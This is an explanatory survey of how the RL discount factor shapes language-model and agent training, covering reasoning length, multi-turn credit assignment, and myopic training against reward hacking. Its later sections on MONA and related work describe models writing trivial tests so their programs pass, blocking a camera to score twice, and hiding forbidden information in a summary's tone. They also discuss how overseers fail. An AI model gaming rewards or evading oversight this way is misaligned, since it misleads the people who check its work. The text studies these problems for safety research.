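If every turn had 500 tokens, a discount factor of 0.99 per turn would equal about 0.99998 per token. But turns vary in length, so the two kinds of discount can favor different behavior. Suppose an agent can solve a task in one turn of 2,000 tokens or in four turns of 200 tokens each, and receives a reward of 1 at the end. With γ = 0.95 per turn, the reward is worth 0.95 after the long turn and 0.81 after the four short ones. With γ = 0.9999 per token, it is worth 0.82 after the long turn and 0.92 after the four short ones.

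### A short answer or a long one

Suppose a model can write a short answer of 500 tokens that is correct 80% of the time, or a long one of 2,500 tokens that is correct 90% of the time. With a discount factor of γ per token, the short answer is worth 0.8γ⁵⁰⁰ and the long one 0.9γ²⁵⁰⁰. These are equal when γ²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.8/0.9, so the long answer is worth more only if γ is above about 0.99994.

| γ per token | Short answer | Long answer | Preferred answer |
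|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.485 | 0.074 | short |
| 0.9999 | 0.761 | 0.701 | short |
| 0.99999 | 0.796 | 0.878 | long |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.900 | long |

The effective horizon at the switch point is about 17,000 tokens, nearly seven times the length of the long answer. It has to be that long because the extra 2,000 tokens improve accuracy so little that a discount removing 11% of the reward over those tokens cancels the gain.

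The conflict disappears if the model can tell which questions need a long answer. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, both kinds of answer solve the same 80, only the long answer solves another ten, and neither solves the rest. On the ten that need it, the long answer is worth more than 0 at any γ above 0, while the short answer is worth 0. For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, the best policy is therefore to write long answers to those ten questions only. It is correct 90% of the time and uses 700 tokens on average. The switch point at 0.99994 matters only for a model that must treat all questions alike.

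### Accuracy first, brevity second

As Ayoub and colleagues prove in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Blackwell-optimal policies put accuracy first and brevity second. Their proof expands the discounted return around γ = 1. Let p be a policy's probability of success, L the average number of steps in its successful runs, and ε = 1 − γ. The return is then approximately:

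J ≈ p[1 − ε(L − 1)]

The error is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε², where H is the maximum number of steps. As ε shrinks, any difference in p outweighs the term with L. If two policies have the same p, the term with L favors the shorter one. For the short and long answers above, the approximation gives a switch point of 0.999946, compared with an exact value of 0.999941.

The theorem also holds if the agent can choose only from a limited set of policies, such as those that a neural network can represent. Naik and colleagues' objection to ranking such policies doesn't apply here. Every run starts from a prompt and ends, so each policy has a single score, its average return over the prompts.

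Ayoub and colleagues show that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists if the set of policies is finite. A finished model that always picks its most likely token meets this condition, because there are only finitely many texts up to the maximum length. A model in training picks tokens at random, with probabilities that vary continuously, so their result doesn't cover it.

They also adapt Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound on the Blackwell discount factor. But the states now include every possible text up to the maximum length, so the bound requires a γ far too close to 1 for any computer to use. A designer therefore has to find a suitable γ by experiment.

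An example with three policies shows what can go wrong if γ is too low. Ayoub and colleagues give the probabilities as symbols, and the following numbers are one possible choice:

- Policy 1 always succeeds, in three steps 80% of the time and in four steps otherwise.
- Policy 2 always succeeds, in three steps 40% of the time and in four steps otherwise.
- Policy 3 takes two steps and succeeds 90% of the time.

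| γ | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.614 | 0.563 | 0.720 |
| 0.9 | 0.794 | 0.761 | 0.810 |
| 0.95 | 0.893 | 0.875 | 0.855 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.900 |

At γ = 1, policies 1 and 2 tie, so the agent has no reason to choose the faster one. For γ between 0.915 and 1, the agent prefers policy 1. Below 0.915, it prefers policy 3 and gives up 10% of its successes to save about one step.

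### Shorter answers to math questions

Ayoub and colleagues tested the idea with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method for language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In their version, a correct answer earned γ^K, where K is the number of tokens in the model's reasoning. They also gave a separate reward for correct formatting, which they did not discount.

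They also excluded the final answer's tokens from K. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

The table compares training with and without discounting on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

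| Test | Model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |

On GSM8K, Qwen's responses became 22% shorter and Llama's became 13% shorter, with no significant change in accuracy. Responses also became shorter for two larger models, which were trained on one set of math problems and tested on others. Phi-4's responses shrank by 33% to 43%. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 61% on AMC 2023, a high-school competition, but fell from 36.9% to 35.7% on a set of olympiad problems. AMC 2023 has only a few dozen questions, so the ten-point gain is weak evidence that shorter reasoning improves accuracy.

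The stable accuracy is less surprising given how the team chose γ. They trained with several discount factors, kept those whose accuracy in training at least matched the undiscounted run, and reported the one with the shortest responses. The results therefore show that some γ below 1 saves tokens without noticeably reducing accuracy, but not that a typical one does. The results tables also don't list the chosen discount factors, and a value that suits 200-token answers would probably be too low for answers of 20,000 tokens.

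In a sweep over γ with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values kept shortening the responses but could also reduce accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues recommend lowering γ until training accuracy begins to dip, using a bisection search to find that point.

### A guessing game

Liu and colleagues discounted per turn in a game where the agent guesses a number from 1 to 50. After each guess, the agent learns whether the number is higher or lower. The fastest strategy is binary search, which means always guessing the middle of the remaining range.

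When the 1.7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 was trained to play a number-guessing game, lower discount factors led to fewer turns. In a sample game at γ = 0.9, the agent guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, then correctly concluded that the number was 22. In another at γ = 0.999, it used all ten attempts and repeated a guess. The paper gives the optimal number of turns for the 50 possible numbers as log₂ 50, or about 5.6, but binary search averages 4.86 guesses and never needs more than six.

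Binary search is optimal for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent with γ = 0.999 didn't have the wrong objective. No strategy can cover more than one number by the first guess, three by the second or seven by the third, and binary search reaches these limits at every turn until no numbers are left. It is also optimal at γ = 1 if the agent has at least six guesses, but slower strategies then do equally well.

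The difference must come from learning. At γ = 0.9, success on the fifth guess is worth 0.66 and success on the tenth is worth 0.39. At γ = 0.999, the values are 0.996 and 0.991, and noise in training can easily hide a gap of only 0.005. The lower γ made the advantage of a good strategy large enough for the agent to learn from it.

This is the opposite of the usual worry about a low γ. It worked because the faster strategy was also more reliable, so the agent could save turns without giving up any successes.

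### Credit for later improvements

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) found that a much lower γ worked best in *Kevin*, where they trained a language model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The model writes a kernel, receives feedback on whether it works and how fast it runs, and then tries to improve it. Each turn gets its own score, which is 0 for an incorrect kernel and 0.3 plus the speedup over a standard implementation for a correct one.

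A failed first attempt can still be useful if it leads to a fast kernel later. Each turn therefore received credit for later scores, discounted by γ per turn. The experiments tested two ways of combining the discounted scores, adding them up and taking only the largest, each with γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8.

Suppose the kernels from three successive turns score 0, 0.8 and 1.5. If a turn's reward is the discounted sum of its own score and later scores, the first turn gets 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.56 at γ = 0.4, and 1.6 at γ = 0.8. If the reward is only the largest of those discounted scores, the first turn gets 0.32 at γ = 0.4, from the second kernel, and 0.96 at γ = 0.8, from the third.

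Summing the scores with γ = 0.4 worked best when the trained model had eight turns to improve its kernel. Taking the largest score with γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns. The final model, trained with sums and γ = 0.4, found a correct kernel for 82% of the test tasks, up from 56% before training. Its kernels' average speed rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of the standard implementation. Most of these gains can't be due to the choice of γ, because a model trained on single attempts also reached 82%, with kernels averaging 0.85 times the standard speed.

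At γ = 0.4, a score three turns later has a weight of only 0.064, but such a short horizon had few drawbacks for this agent. Each training attempt had four turns, so discounting could not make the agent stop early. Each turn also earned its own score, so the last turns still had strong rewards.

A low γ may have made the credit given to each turn less noisy. Baronio and colleagues compared the returns of all turns in a task with the same average, so a higher γ added larger differences that reflected only a turn's position. If every kernel scores 1, for example, the first of four turns has a return of about 1.6 at γ = 0.4 and 3.0 at γ = 0.8, while the last has a return of 1 either way. The researchers didn't test γ = 1, and limited computing power kept them from running a fuller set of comparisons.

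Penalizing long responses directly made performance worse on this task. In the main training run, responses first became shorter, then grew longer again as the model tried more sophisticated solutions.

### A tax on long attempts

The strongest evidence against discounting comes from Ma, Zhu and colleagues' *ProCredit* (2026). They trained agents on AppWorld, where a task can involve dozens of actions in several simulated apps. One task is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off all other alarms. After every turn, the training program checks which parts of the task are complete. The agent earns up to 0.5 for partial progress and 1 for completing the whole task.

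For each turn, the program adds up the rewards from that turn onward and compares the total with the average over all turns of all attempts at the same task. It also compares each whole attempt with the others, without discounting. The table shows the share of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model size (parameters) | γ = 0.95 per turn | γ = 1 | Gain in points |
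|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% ± 2.5 | 71.5% ± 0.5 | 3 |
| 9 billion | 68.2% ± 5.7 | 78.2% ± 2.6 | 10 |
| 35 billion | 65.1% ± 7.4 | 78.7% ± 0.9 | 13.5 |

Results at γ = 0.95 varied a lot between runs, so the small gain for the 4-billion-parameter model could be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the larger gains. A second training method, GiGPO, also did better at γ = 1 for the two larger models.

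Ma and colleagues explain the loss as a "length tax". An extra turn that changes nothing delays all later rewards by one turn. This reduces the credit for each earlier turn by 1 − γ times the discounted value of those later rewards, or 5% of that value at γ = 0.95. The reduction is the same whether the extra turn is a useless repetition or a careful check.

The effect is clearest in groups where every attempt at a task succeeds. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of these groups. When the experimenters recalculated the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, this share fell to between 5% and 16%.

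Discounting can even cause training to discourage a turn in a successful attempt. Suppose one attempt succeeds in 8 turns and another in 16, and ignore the progress rewards. At γ = 0.95, the first turn of the longer attempt has a return of 0.46, while the average over all 24 turns is 0.75. Training that compares returns between turns therefore makes that first turn less likely.

The agents did learn to take fewer turns, and the harder tasks suffered most. For the model with 9 billion parameters, the results were:

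| Difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

The loss on hard tasks was too large to be a sensible trade even at γ = 0.95. Multiplying the success rate by 0.95 to the power of the average number of turns gives a rough discounted value for each agent. On hard tasks, this is 0.039 for the agent trained at γ = 1 and 0.028 for the one trained at γ = 0.95. The agent trained without discounting therefore did better by the discounted measure too. (For the 4-billion-parameter model, the same calculation slightly favors the discounted agent, by 0.040 to 0.036.)

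In another experiment, Ma and colleagues applied the discount only to groups in which every attempt succeeded, so it never acted on training tasks that the agent still sometimes failed. The 9-billion-parameter model still took fewer turns on hard tasks, 28.1 instead of 31.2, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 15.4%. It seems to have learned to take fewer turns on tasks it could already do, and this carried over to tasks that needed more work. The partial discount made almost no difference to the 4-billion-parameter model.

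### Does γ below 1 fit group-based training?

Ma and colleagues cite *GEM* and a guide by Ruiyi Wang and Prithviraj Ammanabrolu for the view that γ below 1 is incompatible with group-based training over several turns. *GEM* argues that GRPO compares a group of attempts that start from the same prompt but are in different states after the first turn. Comparing attempts from the same state at every turn would require a new group for each state, and the number of attempts would grow exponentially.

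Designers usually treat a whole multi-turn interaction as one action with one reward. Liu and colleagues argue that this effectively fixes the discount factor γ at 1, removes the incentive to finish quickly, and gives every turn the same credit. They replace GRPO with a method that calculates a discounted return for each turn and compares it with the batch average.

Discounting can still be used with GRPO, so "incompatible" is too strong. A designer can multiply the reward for a whole attempt by γ^K before GRPO compares it with the rewards for other attempts, as Ayoub and colleagues did for single answers. Each attempt still has only one reward, but a longer success earns less than a shorter one.

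Group-based methods can also discount turn by turn. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, trained a model to solve math problems by writing and running code in up to three turns. They tested four discount factors and measured average accuracy on two sets of problems:

| γ per turn | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
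| 0.5 | 45.4% |
| 0.7 | 45.1% |
| 0.9 | 46.9% |
| 1 | 46.2% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that γ = 0.9 is best, but the comparison with γ = 1 may not be fair. Their full method also gives partial credit to wrong answers whose code resembles that of correct ones. The scores at γ = 1 are identical to those of a version without this partial credit, so they may come from the same run. Without partial credit, γ = 0.9 did worse than γ = 1, scoring 45.3% against 46.2%. The experiment shows that turn-by-turn discounting can work in group-based training, but it doesn't show that discounting improves the results.

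Discounting a whole attempt and discounting turn by turn give different updates. In a successful attempt of 30 turns with one final reward and γ = 0.95, discounting the whole attempt gives every turn a weight of 0.95²⁹, or 0.23. Discounting turn by turn gives weights that rise from 0.23 on the first turn to 1 on the last. Only the equal weights follow the gradient of the discounted return from the start of the attempt. The turn-by-turn version leaves out the outer factor γᵗ, as does the policy-gradient code that Nota and Thomas reviewed, so it changes each turn's share of the credit as well as how much credit a long attempt gets.

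GRPO's reward scaling causes another problem, because it subtracts the group's average reward and then usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose every answer in a group is correct, half with 500 tokens and half with 600. Their rewards differ by about 0.058 at γ = 0.999 per token and by only 0.001 at γ = 0.99999. After the division, the shorter answers score +1 and the longer ones −1 in both cases. On questions that the model always gets right, the pressure for brevity is almost equally strong however close γ is to 1. γ matters more in groups with both right and wrong answers.

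*Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (2026) derives a version of GRPO that does optimize a discounted objective over several turns. It replaces the reward for the whole attempt with the discounted return from each turn and drops the division by the standard deviation. For a group of G samples, the resulting update has the right direction but is smaller by a factor of (G − 1)/G, which a higher learning rate can offset. The derivation compares alternative actions from the same state, so it doesn't resolve the concern raised in *GEM* about the computation needed to sample at every turn.

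### Why the best value differs

Much of the disagreement between the multi-turn experiments comes from differences in task length. The last column of the table shows how much weight a last-turn reward has at the first turn under the discounted setting in each row.

| Study | Turns per attempt | Result | Weight of the last reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | up to 3 | 0.9 about as good as 1 | 0.81 |
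| Liu and colleagues | about 5 with binary search | 0.9 better than 0.999 | 0.66 |
| Baronio and colleagues | 4 in training | 0.4 better than 0.8 over eight test turns | 0.06 |
| Ma and colleagues, 9-billion-parameter model | 16 on easy tasks, 31 on hard ones | 1 better than 0.95 | 0.46 to 0.21 |

Where discounting helped or did little harm, the final reward usually kept most of its weight at the first turn. On the hard AppWorld tasks, it kept only about a fifth. *GROW* (2026), a method for training agents that act on images, supports this explanation because it varied γ within a single method. A moderately lower γ made the agent more efficient on tasks with few steps, but a very low γ hurt performance on tasks with many steps because it gave too little credit to necessary early actions.

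*Kevin* doesn't fit this pattern, and the timing of rewards matters more in that case. An agent can learn from nearby rewards if it earns a score on every turn, but not if it depends on a final reward. However, rewards along the way don't always make a low γ safe. AppWorld agents also earned rewards for progress, but most of their total reward came at the end and they could end an attempt early, whereas the kernel-writing agent in *Kevin* had a fixed number of turns.

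The credit assignment method affects how much discounting lowers the completion rate, even on the same tasks with the same rewards. On AppWorld, GiGPO compares turns at which the agent has completed the same parts of the task, instead of comparing all turns together. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased GiGPO's completion rate by 0.1, 5.5 and 17.4 points at the three model sizes, compared with 3, 10 and 13.5 points for *ProCredit*.

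Another option is to train a second network to estimate the value of each turn, which avoids the need to compare attempts. *Turn-PPO* (2025) does this and reports consistent improvements from tuning γ together with λ, which controls how much the algorithm relies on those estimates instead of observed rewards. Because it tuned both, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from γ.

The math experiments differ from the AppWorld ones in both task length and credit assignment, so they don't show which difference protected accuracy. Training on AppWorld with a discount on whole attempts would help separate the two. If accuracy on hard tasks still fell, the weighting of individual turns could not be the main cause.

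## Making an agent short-sighted on purpose

Designers sometimes choose a low γ because they don't trust the later rewards. If the rewards contain a mistake that only a patient agent can exploit, a short-sighted agent may come closer to what the designer wants.

### Rewards from a person at a keyboard

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone studied agents that people train by pressing one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1). A program called TAMER learns to predict this feedback for every state and action, and the agent uses the predictions as its rewards. The designer doesn't control these rewards but can still choose γ.

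Earlier projects of this kind had all discounted heavily. Even the one with γ = 0.99 used steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its weight. Knox and Stone suspected that a low γ worked because people reward more than they punish. In one earlier experiment, 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments in the first part of the session. In two others, 45 of 46 did so over the whole session.

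Suppose a trainer presses a key to give a reward of 1 for every move towards the goal, including the last one, and gives nothing for a move away from it. An agent one step from the goal can finish and receive 1, or it can step back for 0, step forward for 1, and repeat this forever. Going back and forth is worth γ/(1 − γ²), so finishing is better only if γ is below about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, going back and forth is worth 49.7, so the trainer would have to press the key about 50 times for the last move to make finishing better.

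Knox and Stone call such a loop a "positive circuit". An agent can prefer it to finishing the task because finishing ends the rewards. The same thing can happen when a designer adds a positive constant to every reward in a task that ends. A trainer can break the loop by giving −1 for each step back, which makes finishing better at every γ, but most people punish less than this requires.

Their first experiment used models of the feedback that 19 people had given while training an agent on "mountain car", in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. New agents then learned from each model at γ values from 0 to 1, with at most 400 steps per attempt. At γ = 1, the agents had the worst possible result with all 19 models, and at γ = 0.99 with 18 of them. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so it was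 succeeding at its own objective even though it failed the trainer's task.

Those 19 people had trained agents with γ = 0, and they might have given different feedback to a more patient agent. So in the second experiment, 42 people each trained an agent that used its assigned γ from the start. The agent moved through a grid of 30 cells, and the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Training stopped after the agent had reached the goal five times or after 300 steps.

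Success became less common as γ rose. The differences between γ = 0 and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03) were significant, but with only seven to ten people per group, the experiment couldn't distinguish 0 from 0.7 (p = 0.44). Punishment made up a larger share of trainers' feedback when their agents had a higher γ, and one trainer reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one positive circuit, and an agent that maximized any of those 35 at γ = 1 would never have finished.

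### The same task without an end

An alternative to a low γ is to return the agent to the start after it reaches the goal and keep counting later rewards, as Knox and Stone did in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013). Reaching the goal then no longer ends the agent's reward. In the example above, an agent that keeps walking to the goal receives 1 on every step, which beats going back and forth at any γ below 1.

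When the grid experiment was repeated with 107 usable participants, success no longer dropped at high γ, except possibly at γ = 1, which is unsuitable for a task that never ends. The group with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, but its lead over the other groups with γ below 1 could have been due to chance.

The patient agents had also learned more. Knox and Stone took the successfully trained agents and started them from each of ten cells off the best route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from every one of these cells. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. At γ = 0, feedback can teach an agent which move to make in each cell, but not that the moves are meant to reach a particular place.

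This weakens the case for short-sightedness as a general way to handle positive feedback. Setting γ = 0 avoided the loops but left the agent unable to find a new route. Removing the end of the task also avoided them, with a smaller drawback, at least on a grid small enough for the agent to recalculate every cell's value about 40 times per move.

In larger problems, an agent has to concentrate its calculations on nearby states. When Knox and Stone imposed this limit at γ = 0.99, agents took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for agents that updated every cell. All values started at 0 and most feedback was positive, so the agents valued cells they had already visited more highly than unvisited ones and stayed near them.

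### Foresight from an overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses γ = 0 against a different problem, multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behavior the designer doesn't want. A multi-step hack combines at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an early step might tamper with how the program scores a later one.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favors the action that maximizes:

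r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The sum includes no rewards from later steps. The agent can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer expects them to.

One of the test environments has two steps. In the first, the language model being trained, Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives a programming problem in plain English and writes ten tests for a solution. Another copy of the model grades whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem. In the second step, the model being trained writes the program and is rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passes, with a small penalty for long code. This reward has ten times the weight of the grade for the tests.

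Suppose thorough tests earn 0.10 and the program then passes 70% of them, while trivial tests earn 0.08 and the program passes them all. Ignoring the length penalty, thorough tests are worth 0.10 + 0.7γ and trivial ones 0.08 + γ, so trivial tests are better if γ is above 0.067. These illustrative numbers show why a moderately low γ wouldn't help. The reward for passing comes just one step after the tests are written, so the discount has to remove nearly all of it.

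Farquhar and colleagues trained models with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards and ten runs each. Only the ordinary method passed the reward for the program back to the test-writing step. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary model was already writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalizing letters in each word of a text, none of its tests had more than one word.

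By about 500 steps, the model trained without MONA often wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, its test was an already sorted list, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA model's training reward was lower, but it scored higher on a separate set of good tests that neither model saw.

The experiment isolates the effect of the horizon well because the supervision was identical. It is less informative about how often such hacks would arise in ordinary use, because the researchers built the environment to allow a hack. They also told the base model to act as a bad programmer, since it was already good at these problems and they wanted to leave room for improvement.

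### What the method costs

In theory, MONA need not reduce performance. If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, the agent acts optimally, for the same reason that shaping with those values makes a γ = 0 agent optimal. If the approval instead reflects what an expert would achieve from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can improve on the expert's choice at any step where another action would give a higher return if the expert took over afterwards.

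A real overseer will fail to recognize some good plans, and a MONA agent has no incentive to learn them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Losing such moves would only hurt the agent in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, a move that nobody understands could be brilliant or a reward hack, and a MONA agent has no incentive to learn either kind.

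For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025. They advised developers to watch for reward hacking, correct the rewards when they found it, and consider MONA where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines another environment from the original MONA work, a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box fall in, but the agent can block the camera and then score twice. In the data released with the original work, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. MONA agents never hacked it and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath, an independent researcher, recomputed these rates from the released results and did not retrain the agents,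 so the rates confirm the original analysis more than the finding itself.

The new part of the study replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behavior or to a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best agent never hacked the reward but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. The result suggests that building a useful overseer is the hard part, but it doesn't show that a learned overseer is safe because, as Heath points out, an agent that rarely succeeds at anything has little chance to hack.

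### The argument in three premises

The case for deliberate short-sightedness can be put as follows:

1. An agent that gains nothing from later rewards has no incentive to set them up.
2. The training process really does implement γ = 0.
3. The overseer can judge individual steps well enough to replace the missing foresight.

If all three hold, training won't push the agent towards multi-step hacks, and the agent will still be useful. Each can fail separately.

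### Does γ = 0 remove the incentive?

Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of the claim about incentives with a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect its objective by changing that thing. In ordinary training, arrows lead from the current action through every later state to every later reward, whereas with MONA they lead only to the immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval.

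The proof is sound, but it leaves the agent with incentives to mislead the overseer about the current step and to hack the reward within a single step. In the programming environment, some models wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty discouraged this because the code was long.

An agent can also complete a multi-step hack without an incentive to plan one, if each step happens to look good when the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than deliberate planning, since hacks that look good over a long period are hard to find by accident. This judgment about how common such accidents are seems reasonable, but it is not part of the theorem.

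An agent with γ = 0 also has no incentive to avoid harm that comes later, as with the delayed penalty for polluting a lake. The overseer has to foresee the harm and lower the approval for the step that causes it.

### Does training really implement γ = 0?

Setting γ to 0 in the code may not be enough. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

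| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next one, so it is better when γ is below 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should defect every time, even though this earns −0.5 per step and constant cooperation would earn 0. If the agent learns to cooperate instead, later rewards are influencing its training.

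A basic policy-gradient method with γ = 0 almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still updated itself with γ = 0, but agents that had cooperated on the previous step had higher scores when the program chose which ones to copy.

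To test whether this selection step's longer time horizon was enough to cause the problem, they replaced it with a second policy-gradient method that maximized total reward over several steps. Cooperation appeared again, but not when the total covered only one step.

Q-learning with γ = 0 could fail even without selection. An agent that rarely changes its behavior mostly sees cooperation after cooperation, which gives 0, and defection after defection, which gives −0.5. Cooperation can then look as good as defection, although defection is better after either previous move. When the agent started with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without that memory, it always learned to defect.

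Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent benefits from its cooperation. This brought cooperation close to the level of the basic method in most settings, though it stayed as high as 20% in some small populations. In a simulated news service, population-based training increased the shift in users' interests, and switching environments didn't noticeably reduce that shift.

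These tiny environments were built to make a failure easy to see, but similar selection steps are common. A developer who trains several models at γ = 0 and keeps the one that completes the most tasks is also selecting for long-run results, though from far fewer candidates than the experiment's populations of up to 1,000. How much pressure this creates in practice is an open question.

Training can also be short-sighted when the code sets γ = 1, as MONA's own implementation shows. Heath's version keeps the published setting of γ = 1 for the grid experiment but splits each run into one-step pieces before the update. No later reward can enter a piece, so γ has no effect. To check whether training is short-sighted, an engineer has to trace which rewards affect which actions, including through any selection between models.

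Farquhar and colleagues found some direct evidence that this works. They started one set of agents in the camera environment with a policy that always hacked the reward, and MONA training replaced it with the intended behavior. The hack earned more in total, so it should have persisted if long-run reward had still been reaching the earlier steps.

### Can the overseer judge the steps?

In their post about the method on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah assume that single actions are easier to judge than long plans and that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous than multi-step ones. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the size of a step. A step that contains a day's work can hide a whole plan. A single click is easy to judge, but an overseer can learn little from it about what the agent is working toward. They advise making steps small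 enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage, but concede that nobody knows how small that is for a system much more capable than its overseer.

In some tasks, the overseer doesn't have to be very good. The grader of the programming tests ignored coverage completely, and the model still learned to write useful programs. In the camera environment, agents could tolerate a lot of random error in the approval if they optimized over several steps. But a longer horizon made hacking more likely, so a poor overseer leaves the designer with a narrower range of horizons that are long enough for the agent to succeed and short enough to make hacking unlikely.

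A reader of the post objected that training might produce actions that look good to the overseer but don't accomplish anything. The reply was that occasional mistakes needn't ruin a task. If the overseer approves a click on the wrong link while the agent is booking a restaurant table, it can approve going back on the next step. This reply is convincing for errors that soon become visible, but it doesn't help if the overseer makes the same mistake every time or if a step can't be undone.

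Showing the overseer what happened next can improve its judgment, but it can also bring the hacks back. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a task where a model summarizes a loan application and then decides from the summary alone. The model is supposed to ignore nationality, which perfectly predicts the correct answer in this artificial data. When the researchers set a summary's approval by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

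With the original approval, the MONA model scored about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is roughly the best possible without using nationality. Ordinary training came close to 1 by passing on the forbidden information. The approval therefore has to come from what the overseer expects, not from results. This rules out the easiest way to correct an overseer whose expectations are wrong.

### Short-sighted training and far-sighted models

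Even if all three premises hold, they describe the training objective, not the goals of the finished model. In Knox and Stone's grid world the two are the same, because the agent uses γ to calculate the value of each move before it acts. A language model trained with a policy-gradient method doesn't make this calculation. Its γ determined which rewards changed its parameters during training and has no role afterward.

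A model trained to look only one step ahead can still plan further. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs because people planned the text they learned from. MONA depends on something similar, since it is meant to produce agents that act with foresight.

That foresight may not serve the overseer's goals. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model's goals may differ from its reward. The model might reason about those goals while working on a task and choose a step that commits its later steps to them. Training at γ = 0 gives it no incentive to do this, but the tendency could come from earlier training or develop alongside useful abilities. Richard Ngo raised a related objection to short-sighted training in 2020. Farquhar and colleagues call the concern reasonable but don't think this outcome is inevitable.

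The MONA experiments don't settle the matter, because they tested only for hacks that the task's reward encouraged. The agents that unlearned the camera hack show that MONA can remove an existing multi-step habit, but the approval in that case came from a policy that did the task as intended, so it favored the right move at every step. If a model pursued a goal of its own only through steps that the overseer rated highly, the same training would reinforce those steps.
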